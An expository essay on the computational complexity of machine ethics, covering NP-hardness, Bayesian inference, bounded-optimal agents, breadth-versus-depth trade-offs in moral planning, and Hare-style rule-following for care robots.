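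At a billion combinations per second, checking every combination of 50 ingredients takes 13 days, and checking every combination of 60 takes about 37 years. (Stenseke gives 37 billion years for 60, which is roughly the time at one combination per second.) Doubling the computer's speed allows only one more ingredient in the same time. Complexity theorists therefore count steps rather than seconds, and usually count them for the hardest inputs of each size.

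A problem is *tractable* if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a polynomial in the input size *n*, such as n² or n³. The exponential 2ⁿ eventually outgrows every polynomial. Stenseke warns that this definition is a rough guide. A problem is still tractable if its fastest method takes n¹⁰⁰ steps, which is too slow to be useful. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps is practical if *n* never exceeds 5.

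*P* is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Suppose a care robot has 30 helpful actions available, some pairs of which are dangerous together, and it needs to know whether there is a set of 12 that contains no dangerous pair. To check a proposed set, the robot only has to check 66 pairs. Finding such a set is harder, because there are about 86 million candidates. Some methods can skip many of them, but no known method solves every case of this kind of problem in polynomial time.

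A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP. It is *NP-complete* if it is also in NP, as the problem of compatible actions is. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, in which case no NP-hard problem is tractable. Whether they differ was still unsolved in late November 2026, according to The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026).

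### Choosing with a perfect oracle

Stenseke first separates the computation needed for choosing from the computation needed for predicting by giving his agent an *oracle*, an imaginary device that returns the moral value of any outcome in a single step. The agent can then find the best of *n* actions with *n* queries. If it has to look up several values for each action, such as pleasure, fairness and trust, it needs *n* times the number of values, and both tasks are tractable.

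The computation required rises steeply when the agent can combine actions, and even more steeply when their order matters. For example, giving a patient a painkiller before lifting her has a different result from giving it afterwards. The table shows the number of plans to check if the agent never repeats an action.

| Actions available | One action | Up to two, in order | Any set | Any set, in any order |
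|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 1,048,575 | about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ |

With four actions, the 64 ordered plans consist of 4 with one action, 12 with two, 24 with three and 24 with all four. At a billion queries per second, the number of queries in the last column for 20 actions would take about 210 years to run.

Limiting the length of a plan keeps the number of simulations manageable. Vanderelst and Winfield's humanoid robot missed a second rescue, but not because the computation was intractable. It had at most five destinations to evaluate, so adding every ordered pair would have raised the number of simulations only from 5 to 25.

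The exponential number of queries for sets of actions doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture. If the oracle's values follow no pattern, an agent that skips even one set cannot know whether that set was the best, so it has to make all 2ⁿ − 1 queries.

However, real consequences usually follow patterns. If the value of a set is the sum of the values of its actions, *n* queries are enough, and the agent takes every action with a positive value. If actions interact only in pairs, n(n + 1)/2 queries give the agent all the information it needs, or 465 queries for 30 actions. Finding the best set from the results is still NP-hard in general, but the difficulty is now in the calculation rather than the number of queries, and calling it intractable assumes that P differs from NP.

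### Predicting without an oracle

A real agent has to make its own forecasts. Stenseke considers agents that use a *Bayesian network*, which resembles a structural causal model but gives each variable a probability for every combination of its direct causes' values. His example has eight yes-or-no variables. A public holiday affects how many operators work at a railway station. The holiday, staffing and rain affect how stressed they are, and staffing and stress affect the chance of a runaway trolley. The remaining variables are whether somebody pulls a lever and which people the trolley is heading for. The agent can use the network to calculate the probability of a collision on a public holiday, or the effect of pulling the lever.

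This calculation is easy if the variables form a chain, with each depending only on the one before. In networks of arbitrary shape, exact inference is NP-hard, because it can be used to solve *3-SAT*, a standard NP-complete problem. The problem is to determine whether some setting of *n* switches meets every condition on a list, where each condition names three switch positions and requires at least one of them.

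1. Make each switch a variable that is on or off with probability 1/2.
2. Add a variable for each condition, which is true if the switches meet it.
3. Add a chain of variables that keeps track of whether the switches have met every condition so far. The last variable in the chain is true only if they meet all of them.

The probability that the last variable is true equals the number of successful settings divided by 2ⁿ. If this probability is above zero, a solution exists. A fast method for exact inference would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, along with every other problem in NP.

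Stenseke adds that even approximate inference is NP-hard. In the network above, an estimate always within a factor of two of the true value would be zero exactly when the true value is zero, so computing it would also solve 3-SAT.

This result is less of a problem for a care robot than it sounds. A robot that knows the current state of the world can estimate the risk of a fall by running its forward model 1,000 times and counting the simulated falls. If the true risk is 0.02, the estimate will typically be off by less than half a percentage point, however many variables the model has. That is accurate enough for Robot F, which switches from lifting to calling a nurse at a risk of 0.12.

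Sampling works much less well for rare disasters. A harm that happens once in a million lifts will almost certainly not appear in 1,000 simulated ones. Sampling also works poorly when the robot has to infer hidden causes from what it sees, such as which of many possible illnesses explains a patient's pale skin and confusion. Most simulated patients will not match all the observations, and the robot learns little from those that don't.

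Some restrictions make inference in Bayesian networks tractable. Exact calculation is feasible if the network is shaped almost like a tree, and there is a polynomial-time approximation if none of its probabilities is close to zero. Stenseke points out that reality may not satisfy such restrictions.

### A world that changes while the agent decides

Agents usually act repeatedly in surroundings they can only partly see, a situation that can be modelled as a partially observable Markov decision process. Finding the best strategy for a limited number of steps is *PSPACE-complete*, which makes it one of the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and at least as hard as any problem in NP. With an unlimited number of steps, the problem is *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case.

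Stenseke also illustrates the *restless bandit* problem with a kindergarten that has more children than babysitters. The manager has to decide which children get attention at each moment, while the others keep misbehaving. Finding the best allocation is PSPACE-hard, even if every change in every child is perfectly predictable. Three care robots with twenty patients would face much the same problem. An agent could foresee exactly what each patient would do with and without its help, and still be unable to work out in a reasonable time whom to help first.

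Determining whether the best possible reward is above zero is also PSPACE-hard, so an efficient method with a guaranteed approximation is unlikely to exist. But Stenseke notes that such guarantees become possible if the number of patients attended to only has to be right on average over time.

### What rests on unproved assumptions

These results have different foundations.

| Task | Result | What its difficulty rests on |
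|---|---|---|
| Best set of *n* actions, with an arbitrary oracle | 2ⁿ − 1 queries | Counting alone |
| Exact inference in any Bayesian network | NP-hard | P ≠ NP |
| Best strategy with partial observation, limited steps | PSPACE-complete | P ≠ PSPACE, which follows if P ≠ NP |
| Best strategy with partial observation, unlimited steps | Undecidable | A proof that no algorithm exists |

Stenseke's claim in a footnote that PSPACE-hard problems remain intractable whether or not P equals NP is too strong. They might well remain intractable if P equalled NP, but that would need its own proof.

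A second conjecture, the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, once supported the pessimistic reading of these results. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced it in 1999, and it held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant *c* above zero. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026 with an AI-written proof. Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that the new algorithm's running time is roughly 2 to the power of n log log n / √(log n), ignoring constants. This exponent grows more slowly than *n*, so the running time is less than exponential but more than polynomial.

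NP-hardness therefore implies only that a problem has no polynomial-time method, assuming P differs from NP. "NP-hard" never strictly meant "needs exponential time", but the hypothesis made that shorthand look safe, and Stenseke describes intractable problems as those whose running time grows exponentially or faster.

The new algorithm also counts the solutions, as does the one in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The probability in the switch network above is the number of solutions divided by 2ⁿ, so exact inference in that kind of network no longer takes exponential time either.

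None of this will make a robot faster. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow adds that the result gives nothing new for some other NP-complete problems, including Subset Sum, to which Stenseke compares his salad example. The result also doesn't change the number of queries to an arbitrary oracle.

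### Judging a plan that already exists

Checking a plan can be much easier than finding one, and how much easier depends on the ethical principle. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) extended machine ethics from single actions to whole plans. In a longer 2020 article, the three worked out how much computation this requires, and Stenseke reports their results. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022) sets out formal definitions of ethical principles.

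| Principle | When it permits a plan | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Act-deontology | None of the actions is inherently bad | Linear in the size of the input |
| Do no harm | The plan causes none of the bad facts that hold at the end | co-NP-complete |
| Utilitarianism | The final state is at least as good as every state the agent could have reached | PSPACE-complete |

A deontological test checks the plan against a list of bad actions, which takes only one pass through the plan. Checking that a plan causes no harm is *co-NP-complete*, which means it is an NP-complete problem with the yes and no answers swapped. A harm can be demonstrated quickly once it has been found, but showing that there is none may require a long search. The utilitarian test has to consider every state that any other plan could have reached, and a world described by 30 yes-or-no facts can have over a billion states.

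A deontological agent can judge a given plan in linear time, but finding a plan that reaches its goal without any forbidden action is still a planning problem, and planning is PSPACE-complete in general. The utilitarian test takes a lot of computation because the plan must lead to the best reachable state. Wyner and colleagues' agent accepts any consequences that meet its minimums, so it could simulate the plan once and check the final state, at least where the effects of actions are certain.

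Reynolds (2005), in *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, defined a condition that an action must satisfy under each theory. He found that hedonism was less complex than consequentialism and deontology, which were equally complex. Stenseke and Balkenius, in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, report that consequentialism and deontology both took exponential time in the worst case. They think this conflicts with Lindner and colleagues' findings and is a sign that researchers still understand the subject poorly.

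The two results may not conflict, since they concern different tasks and different versions of the theories. How much computation it takes to check a duty depends mostly on how much prediction is involved. An agent can check "Never give a patient someone else's medicine" with one comparison, but it needs a forecast to check Asimov's rule against letting a human come to harm, which is also a duty.

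### Three algorithms in a simulated world

Stenseke and Balkenius also measured costs directly. They built simulated worlds of ten situations, each with several possible actions whose values were random whole numbers from −40 to 40. The agents didn't know these values until they had tried the actions. Three algorithms each made 300 decisions:

- *ConsExplore* tries every action in a situation, and from then on compares all the recorded values each time before picking the best.
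- *ConsExploit* repeats any action it knows to have a positive value, and tries a new one only if it hasn't found one yet.
- *ConsExploreDeo* explores like ConsExplore, then saves the best action as a rule of the form "in situation X, do Y".

The average results levelled off after about 100 decisions. ConsExplore and ConsExploreDeo both ended up choosing the best actions, but ConsExploreDeo used a twentieth of the computation. ConsExploit was also much faster than ConsExplore, but the actions it chose were only satisfactory.

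Stenseke and Balkenius present the saving in computation as an advantage of deontological rules, but any program can save computation by storing an answer instead of working it out again. The rules worked perfectly because the ten situations recurred exactly and the values never changed. Exploration was also harmless, which it would not be on a hospital ward. Stenseke and Balkenius acknowledge that real environments are far more complex, and add that the ethical decision itself may take trivial resources compared with training a system or equipping it with sensors.

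### The halting problem

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, argues that a certain kind of machine cannot be a moral agent. His argument uses Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that ran the checker on itself and then did the opposite of what the checker predicted, so the checker would be wrong about that program.

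Passamonti applies this to explicit ethical machines that infer their principles from data. He imagines a military drone on its way to strike an airbase. Its learned principles are to destroy military targets, minimise collateral damage and respect international law. Just before the strike, civilians gather near the target. The drone has to reconsider, and if its reasoning never ends, it will carry on and bomb them without having decided to. Ruling this out would require a "Moral Checking Machine" that could establish in advance that the drone will always reach a decision. Passamonti holds that the halting problem makes such a machine impossible, and that an agent without this guarantee is not a moral agent. He grants that the drone may be able to compute many of its decisions.

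Turing's theorem is too weak to support the argument. It rules out a single checker that can tell whether any given program will stop, but engineers can still write a particular program so that it always stops, and prove that it does. A neural network with a fixed number of layers performs the same number of steps on every input of a given size, regardless of how it was trained or how hard it is to interpret. A language model could go on producing text indefinitely, but its developer can cap the length.

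The drone's designers could also add a timer that aborts the strike if the drone hasn't reached a decision within two seconds. Passamonti could reply that an abort triggered by a timer is not a decision about the civilians. This may be a fair point about what moral agency involves, but it no longer relies on the halting problem, and the abort would still spare the civilians. He also assumes that a human operator would always decide, which is doubtful, since people under pressure sometimes freeze.

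Passamonti's demand for a guarantee contrasts oddly with Dyrkolbotn and colleagues' account of explicit agency, which requires that observers be *unable* to guarantee that the machine will always act ethically. Passamonti wants a weaker guarantee, that the machine will always reach a decision, but he treats the lack of one as disqualifying.

### Whether perfect moral machines are impossible

Stenseke concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible" and that developers should instead aim for the best that limited resources allow. If a perfect machine must quickly find the best outcome in every possible problem of any size, he is right, and people probably can't meet that standard either. For many kinds of problem, though, his conclusion depends on P differing from NP.

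The conclusion is much less informative about any particular machine. Worst-case hardness means that every fast method fails on some inputs, but a given robot may never encounter them. Robot F, for example, chooses between two or three actions and has one hidden variable to account for. Stenseke concedes that intractability hardly matters when inputs stay small, and that an analysis of a self-driving car's moral competence offers little insight unless it is based on that car's actual capacities. Similarly, the undecidability result applies to plans with no final step, but a robot deciding whether to lift a patient can stop looking ahead at some point.

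He concentrates on exact solutions partly because anyone who accepts an approximation has to say how close is close enough, and the answer may vary from case to case. Designers can't avoid this difficulty by demanding perfection, because they already have to decide how much risk of a fall is acceptable.

Stenseke also concludes, in what he calls the Moral Tractability Thesis, that a moral theory meant to guide agents should set them problems they can solve with the time, memory and knowledge they have. Otherwise, when an agent causes harm, nobody can clearly tell whether it did wrong or merely lacked the competence to do better.

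When a full search is intractable, the usual practical response is to search for as long as time permits and then take the best plan found. How well this works depends on how the good plans are distributed. Suppose a robot can choose any set of one or more actions from 20, which gives 1,048,575 possible sets, but has time to evaluate only 1,000 picked at random. Its chance of finding the very best set is about one in a thousand, but its chance of finding at least one in the top 1% is over 99.99%. If all the sets in the top 1% are nearly as good as the best, the robot loses almost nothing by stopping early. But if only one set would save a patient, finding another in the top 1% does not help her, and the robot needs some knowledge of what is wrong with her to narrow the search.

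## Dividing limited computation between breadth and depth

A robot that can't check every plan has to leave something out. It can look less far ahead, consider fewer of the people it affects, or use a quicker method that is sometimes wrong. Comparing it with a perfect reasoner is a poor way to judge how well it chose among these options.

### The best program for a given machine

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) proposed a standard that a real machine can meet. A perfectly rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility at every instant, which no machine can do in a complicated world because calculation takes time. Much of AI research had settled for programs that eventually find what would have been the best action when they started. A chess program of this kind picks the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. An agent could instead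 work out which calculations are worth doing, but that also takes time and is often harder than the original problem.

Russell and Subramanian therefore look for the best program rather than the best action. An agent is *bounded-optimal* if it runs the program

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E)

Here M is the machine, E is the set of environments it might face, with a probability for each, and V is the expected utility of running program *l* on M. The maximum is over the programs that M can run, so at least one of them always meets the standard.

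Suppose a machine has three decision procedures that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 on average. A deadline arrives at a random moment within 10 seconds, and having no answer by then is worth nothing. The slowest procedure gives the best answers but meets the deadline only 30% of the time, so running it alone is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The 5-second procedure is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and no sequence of the three does better. In a simulated mail-sorting machine, a well-chosen sequence of neural networks beat the best single network by about 7% on the same hardware.

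Russell and Subramanian give efficient methods for arranging procedures under several kinds of deadline, but they admit that the best program is likely to be hard to find when a machine can run a wider range of programs. They therefore also offer a looser standard, under which a program is good enough if, roughly, it would do as well on a machine faster by some constant factor as any rival does on the original machine.

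### Breadth, depth and their cost

*Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) applies a similar idea to moral decisions. It represents a situation as a network in which each node is a party whose welfare matters and each link means that one party directly affects another. An agent with limited resources can simplify the network by merging several parties into one node, but it must then treat them identically.

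The *breadth* of the agent's representation is its number of nodes plus its number of links. Its *depth* is its horizon. The true value of a policy *a* is the sum of the welfare U at every future step *t*, with later steps counting for less:

M(a) = Σ γᵗ U(s(t))

Here s(t) is the state of all the parties at step *t*, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. An agent of limited depth sums only over the steps within its horizon.

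Representing more parties takes more computation, and so does simulating them for longer. For breadth *b* and horizon *H*, Kanwal and colleagues assume that

cost = αb + βbHᵖ

where α and β are positive constants and *p* is at least 1. The first term covers storing the network and the second covers simulating it. If the agent has a budget B, the longest horizon it can afford is

H = (B/(βb) − α/β)^(1/p)

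A broader representation leaves less computation for looking ahead. With a large budget and *p* = 1, doubling the breadth roughly halves the horizon.

### Moderating a polarised network

The example is a social network of five users: two extremists, two moderates and a connector, who is the only link between the two pairs. Each user has a polarisation score, which starts at 1 for the extremists, 0.6 for the connector and 0 for the moderates. At each step, a user's score becomes 0.9 times a weighted average of their own score and their neighbours' scores, plus an amount for any resentment.

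The platform can sanction users once, at the start. A sanction lowers a user's score to 0.2 and cuts their influence to a tenth, but it creates resentment, which fades by 5% per step. Welfare is lower when users are polarised and when linked users disagree.

| Policy | Horizon 2 | Horizon 10 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanction nobody | −0.765 | −1.304 | −1.348 |
| Sanction the extremists | −0.297 | −0.581 | −0.634 |
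| Sanction the extremists and the connector | −0.088 | −0.715 | −0.955 |

A planner with a horizon of 2 sanctions both the extremists and the connector, while a planner with a horizon of 10 sanctions only the extremists, which is the best of these policies in the long run. The *regret* of a choice is the value of the best available policy minus the value of the chosen one, with both values calculated over an unlimited horizon. The planner with a horizon of 2 has a regret of about 0.32.

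The published parameters also give the contribution of each step, after discounting. Step 0 is the moment of the sanctions.

| Step | Extremists only | Extremists and connector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.105 | −0.025 |
| 1 | −0.191 | −0.063 |
| 2 | −0.075 | −0.088 |
| 3 | −0.056 | −0.098 |
| 4 | −0.043 | −0.096 |
| 5 | −0.034 | −0.089 |
| 6 | −0.027 | −0.079 |

The scores for horizon 2 are the sums of the first two rows. The paper's formula would include one more step, which changes the scores but not the winner at either horizon. The harsher policy does worse at every step from 2 onwards, but its early lead lasts until step 6, when the totals are −0.531 and −0.539. A planner that extended its horizon from 2 to 6 would do three times as much simulation and still make the same mistake. Its regret drops to zero only at horizon 7.

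Kanwal and colleagues attribute the reversal to the connector's resentment, which slowly spreads through all its links. In their model, though, most of the early damage is among the extremists. Under the milder policy, the platform sanctions only the extremists, and five-sixths of the influence on each of them comes from the connector, whom the moderates calm down. Under the harsher policy, the platform also sanctions the connector, and two-thirds of that influence comes from the extremists themselves, who stay angry. At step 6, the extremists' polarisation is 0.57 under the harsher policy and 0.31 under the milder one, while the moderates' polarisation is still lower under the harsher policy, at 0.04 compared with 0.12.

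A planner with too little breadth makes the same mistake for a different reason. If it merges the extremists and the connector into a single party, it has to sanction all three or none. This rules out the best policy, so the planner's regret is again about 0.32, however far ahead it looks.

The two extremists are interchangeable in this example, as are the two moderates, so a planner can merge each pair and still find the best policy. To see how merging helps, suppose that α, β and *p* are all 1 and the budget is 40 (these numbers are invented). The breadths below count only links between different groups.

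| What the planner distinguishes | Breadth | Longest horizon | Sanctions | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five users | 11 | 2 | Extremists and connector | 0.32 |
| Extremists, connector, moderates | 5 | 7 | Extremists only | 0 |
| Extremists with connector, moderates | 3 | 12 | Extremists and connector | 0.32 |

The planner with the most detailed picture of the network and the planner with the longest horizon both make the wrong choice. The planner in the middle row chooses correctly with the same computing budget because it ignores only distinctions that don't matter. Kanwal and colleagues call such an improvement moral progress, which they define as lower expected regret under the same budget. In practice, a planner may not know which distinctions matter until it has run the simulation it was trying to avoid.

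### Regret that a better strategy could avoid

Suppose one planner can look only two steps ahead, while another could look ten steps ahead but stops after two. Both sanction the connector, and each has a regret of 0.32. Only the second could have avoided that regret by looking further, but regret alone doesn't distinguish between them.

The missing quantity is *avoidable regret*, a term coined here for the part of expected regret that a better strategy could have removed under the same limits on computation:

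avoidable regret = expected regret of the agent's strategy − lowest expected regret of any strategy within the same limits

Russell and Subramanian study a very similar quantity, the difference in value between the best program for a machine and the program it runs. They prove an upper limit on this difference for agents that learn their decision procedures from experience.

Whether a planner's regret was avoidable depends on which strategies count as alternatives. A fixed rule, such as "never sanction a user for connecting two groups", might have spared both planners their regret, and following it takes almost no computation. In the basic model of Kanwal and colleagues, a strategy sets only the breadth and the horizon, so the rule is not an alternative. If every program that the machine can run counts, the rule is an alternative, and even the short-sighted planner's regret may have been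 avoidable.

One good outcome does not show this, because the planner has to choose a strategy before it knows which network it will face. Suppose that 80% of networks resemble the one above. In the other 20%, the two-step planner correctly sanctions the connector, and following the rule produces a regret of 0.5. The planner's expected regret is 0.8 × 0.32 = 0.26, while the rule's is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, so at least 0.16 of the planner's regret is avoidable. If only half of all networks resemble the example, the planner's expected regret is 0.16 and the rule's is 0.25, so the planner is right to ignore the rule, even though following it would have helped in the example.

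The same distinction applies to the care robots. Robot S averages 2 points less per patient than Robot F, but no program could avoid that loss, because S has no blood pressure reading and lifting everyone is the better of its two options. S is therefore bounded-optimal. If F ran the same program and ignored its sensor, it would also lose 2 points per patient, but it could avoid all of that loss by using the sensor.

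Kanwal and colleagues can't represent this difference in their model. They assume that the agent knows the world's current state and how the world will respond to each action, so all the regret comes from merging parties or stopping the simulation early.

### What the trade-off assumes

The trade-off between breadth and depth follows directly from Kanwal and colleagues' formula for the computation required, which they chose partly because it is easy to work with. The formula leaves out the computation needed to search through possible plans. The platform in the example acts only once, but in their general framework an agent can act at every step. With five users to sanction or leave alone, the agent has 32 options per step, which makes 1,024 plans over two steps and about 10¹⁵ over ten. If it had to compare all of these, greater depth would require far more computation than the formula implies.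 Kanwal and colleagues acknowledge that search can be exponential in the worst case, the same difficulty that makes many of Stenseke's problems intractable.

Designers can also save computation in ways that the formula doesn't cover. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes robots that plan at two time scales. One model plans a few large moves towards the goal, and another works out the small actions needed for the next move. In a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block, this raised the success rate on the longest problems from 17% to 61%. On medium-length problems, it could do better than ordinary planning while using a third of the computation. Such a planner looks further ahead without merging objects or people in the scene.

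A planner with a short horizon can still account for what happens beyond it. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a planner that simulates a few steps and then adds a learned estimate of the long-term value of the resulting state. In the moderation example, everything after the first two steps is worth −0.337 if the platform sanctions only the extremists and −0.867 if it sanctions the connector too. A two-step planner with even a rough estimate of these numbers would choose correctly. Most of the computation would happen earlier, in training, and the estimate could be wrong for an unfamiliar network.

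Kanwal and colleagues also assume that every simulated step is accurate, so extra depth costs computation but adds no errors. With a learned forward model, looking further can make decisions worse. *HaM-World* (2026) reports a test on four simulated control tasks, in which only the planning horizon changed:

| Task | Score at 6 steps | Best score | Score at 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 58.9 | 63.6 (12 steps) | 61.7 |
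| Cheetah | 184.4 | 196.2 (14 steps) | 168.1 |
| Finger | 254.0 | 254.0 (6 steps) | 36.0 |
| Reacher | 150.6 | 150.6 (6 steps) | 126.0 |

Planning 20 steps ahead took three to five times as long as planning 6 steps ahead and gave lower scores on three of the four tasks. The best planning horizon therefore depends on the quality of the model as well as the budget. *POMRL* (2022) finds that the best horizon gets longer as the agent gets more data. An agent with a poor model might be right to stop planning early even when it has plenty of computation left.

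The verdict in the moderation example depends on another assumption, the welfare function, which counts an extremist's polarisation as heavily as a moderate's. If the platform cared only about keeping moderates from becoming polarised, the harsher policy would be better at every horizon beyond the first moment, and the short-sighted planner would have been right. Someone therefore has to decide whose polarisation matters before a planner's regret can be measured.

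Finally, the model leaves out the computation needed to choose the breadth and the horizon. Russell and Subramanian made a similar objection to earlier theories of rationality, because deciding what to calculate is itself a calculation. Their standard avoids the problem because time spent on such decisions counts against the program.

### Ethical theories as ways of saving effort

Kanwal and colleagues go on to interpret ethical theories as strategies for reasoning with limited resources:

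| Theory | Breadth | Depth | How it saves effort or judges outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | High | Moderate | Adds up everyone's welfare |
| Deontology | Moderate | Moderate | Rules out forbidden actions before searching |
| Contractualism | Low | High | Looks at whoever does worst |
| Virtue ethics | Very low | None | Acts on dispositions learned earlier |
| Care ethics | Local | Moderate | Concentrates on close relationships |

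Contractualism is the view that an action is right if one can justify it to each person it affects. On this interpretation, two people with the same values might disagree because one considers more people and the other looks further ahead.

This plausibly explains some disagreements. But Kanwal and colleagues call the theories in the table "caricatured", and the table includes differences that have nothing to do with limited resources. Suppose one policy gives two people 10 and 1, and another gives them 4 each. Adding up welfare favours the first policy, 11 to 8. Comparing the worst-off person under each favours the second, 4 to 1. Both calculations are trivial and the outcomes are certain, so unlimited computation would not settle the disagreement. Kanwal and colleagues accept that some disputes are about values, but this example makes it hard to treat utilitarianism and contractualism as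 two approximations of the same ideal.

### Letting the agent decide how hard to think

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) divide computation differently in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*. Their ideal is the agreement that everyone affected would reach with unlimited time and information. An agent can rarely work that out, so it picks from methods ranging from stored rules to a simulated negotiation. It should use the method with the highest expected benefit to the parties after subtracting a penalty for the time and computation used, so a slow method is worth using only when it is likely to improve the decision enough to outweigh that penalty.

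They tested the idea by prompting four language models with 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a protected file when the colleague who owns it is unreachable. Following the usual rule gave the right answer in half the cases, while breaking it would benefit everyone in the other half.

When told to apply rules, the models used little text and did almost perfectly on the easy cases but poorly on the hard ones. When told to simulate a negotiation, they did almost perfectly on both but used the most text. When told to choose a method for each case, they mostly reserved negotiation for the hard cases, and both their accuracy and the amount of text they used fell between those of the other two approaches.

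The experiment suggests that a model can often tell which cases need more thought, a skill that an agent with limited computation needs. It is weaker evidence that negotiation gives the right answers. The researchers wrote the correct answers based on what a negotiation would produce, so the method was bound to do well.

Developers or users can turn extra reasoning on or off in many commercial language models. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five models 100 moral scenarios with this setting off (or at its minimum) and then on. The majority verdict changed in 1% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and in 9% for Qwen3.5. The average amount of extra reasoning ranged from 33 tokens per answer for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen.

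On the 21 scenarios where the models' verdicts had differed, extra reasoning brought the verdicts somewhat closer together, but the effect was too small to be statistically significant. Philosophers also dispute many of these scenarios, and Madur did not try to determine which verdicts were correct. The results therefore show how often more computation changed a model's verdict, but not whether it reduced the model's regret.

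## When an agent should follow rules instead of its own predictions

An agent with poor forecasts can instead follow a rule that somebody worked out earlier, with more time or better information. The philosopher R. M. Hare thought people should follow such rules most of the time, even though he also thought careful moral reasoning leads to the same judgments as utilitarianism.

### The archangel and the prole

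In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare imagined two extreme characters. The archangel has "superhuman powers of thought, superhuman knowledge, and no human weaknesses" (quoted on the biography website *Philosophers*). In a new situation, he sees the consequences of every option at once and chooses a principle that he could accept whichever of the people involved he turned out to be. The prole can't reason like this and depends on simple rules. Hare called the archangel's method critical thinking and the prole's intuitive thinking. Real people can do some of both, but they are not very good at critical thinking.

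Hare (1978), in *Moral Conflicts*, explains why people need rules. They often have to act under stress and without time to think. They also can't learn very complicated principles, but without general principles they would meet every situation unprepared, like a driver who has to work out afresh at each moment what to do with the steering wheel and the brake. Finally, people "cook" their reasoning to suit themselves. They can easily believe, for example, that a convenient lie does a lot of good and little harm.

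But rules can conflict. In Hare's example, he has promised his children a picnic on the river when a lifelong friend from Australia turns up for a single afternoon and wants to see the Oxford colleges. Intuition supports both duties, so he needs critical thinking to choose between them.

Hare disliked the phrase "rules of thumb" for everyday moral principles because a navigator can drop a rule of thumb without feeling guilty. A decent person who lies to a border guard to protect a refugee feels guilty even if she is certain that the lie is right, and Hare thought she would be a worse person if she didn't.

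Some of his reasons apply only weakly to machines. A computer can store far more rules than a child can learn, and Winfield's robot decided what to do from scratch every half second. But machines also run out of time, and their forecasts can be badly wrong.

### Rules first or calculation first

In 2020, the philosopher William Bauer turned Hare's theory into a design for an artificial moral agent. The agent has a store of moral rules and a "utility calculator" that estimates which action would produce the most happiness. It looks for a rule first, and calculates only if its rules don't settle the matter and it has enough time and information. The result can become a new rule. Bauer offered this as a rival to a design by Don Howard and Ioan Muntean, whose agent learns virtuous dispositions from examples. *Moral Challenges for Bauer’s Project of a Two-level Utilitarian AMA* (2022) compares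 the two designs and concludes that both have serious problems, which come from the complex relationship between human cognition and moral reasoning.

Gary Comstock and Joshua Lucas reversed the order in *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, where their imagined medical agent, HedonMed, calculates first. It falls back on rules when it lacks information or when its internal clock shows that it can't finish in time. Even then it keeps calculating, and it replaces the rule with its answer once it has one.

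The order matters when a rule and a calculation disagree. Suppose Robot S has no blood pressure sensor and is given the rule "never lift a patient without a blood pressure reading". It will always call a nurse. The table compares the two wards from the earlier examples, in points per patient. On the second ward, half the patients have low blood pressure, and S learned the risk of lifting from misleading records.

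| | First ward | Second ward |
|---|---|---|
| S's estimate for lifting everyone | 5 | 8 |
| True average for lifting everyone | 5 | −7 |
| True average for following the rule | −2 | −2 |

If S calculates first, it lifts everyone on both wards, because the calculation takes almost no time. If S follows the rule first, it calls a nurse on both wards. Per patient, the rule does 7 points worse than calculating on the first ward and 5 points better on the second. A designer who doesn't know which kind of ward S will work on should therefore install the rule only if the chance of the second kind is above 7/12, or about 58%.

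Bauer considered the objection that people would lose confidence in moral rules if calculation could settle conflicts between them. He replied that this would not be a problem for a machine, because confidence plays no part in how it works. But patients also need confidence in the robot, as Baum and colleagues argued about the hospital robot that leaves a dying patient to recharge its battery.

### Rules for a biased reasoner

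The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky developed Hare's point about self-serving reasoning in a blog post, *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008). He suggested that humans evolved to believe sincerely that they should take power for everyone's benefit, and then to use that power for their own benefit. He called such a brain "corrupted hardware". If seizing power seems to someone with this kind of brain like the best thing for her group, that is weak evidence that it is.

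He concluded that people should adopt rules that sound paradoxical, such as not cheating to seize power for the good of the tribe, even when it would be good for the tribe. An invented example shows why this can make sense. Suppose 100 people each become convinced that taking power would do 50 points of good. Ten are right, and the other 90 would do 50 points of harm. If they all act, the total is 500 − 4,500 = −4,000, compared with 0 if a rule stops them all. The rule blocks ten good actions, but nobody can make an exception for them because the other 90 people feel just as sure.

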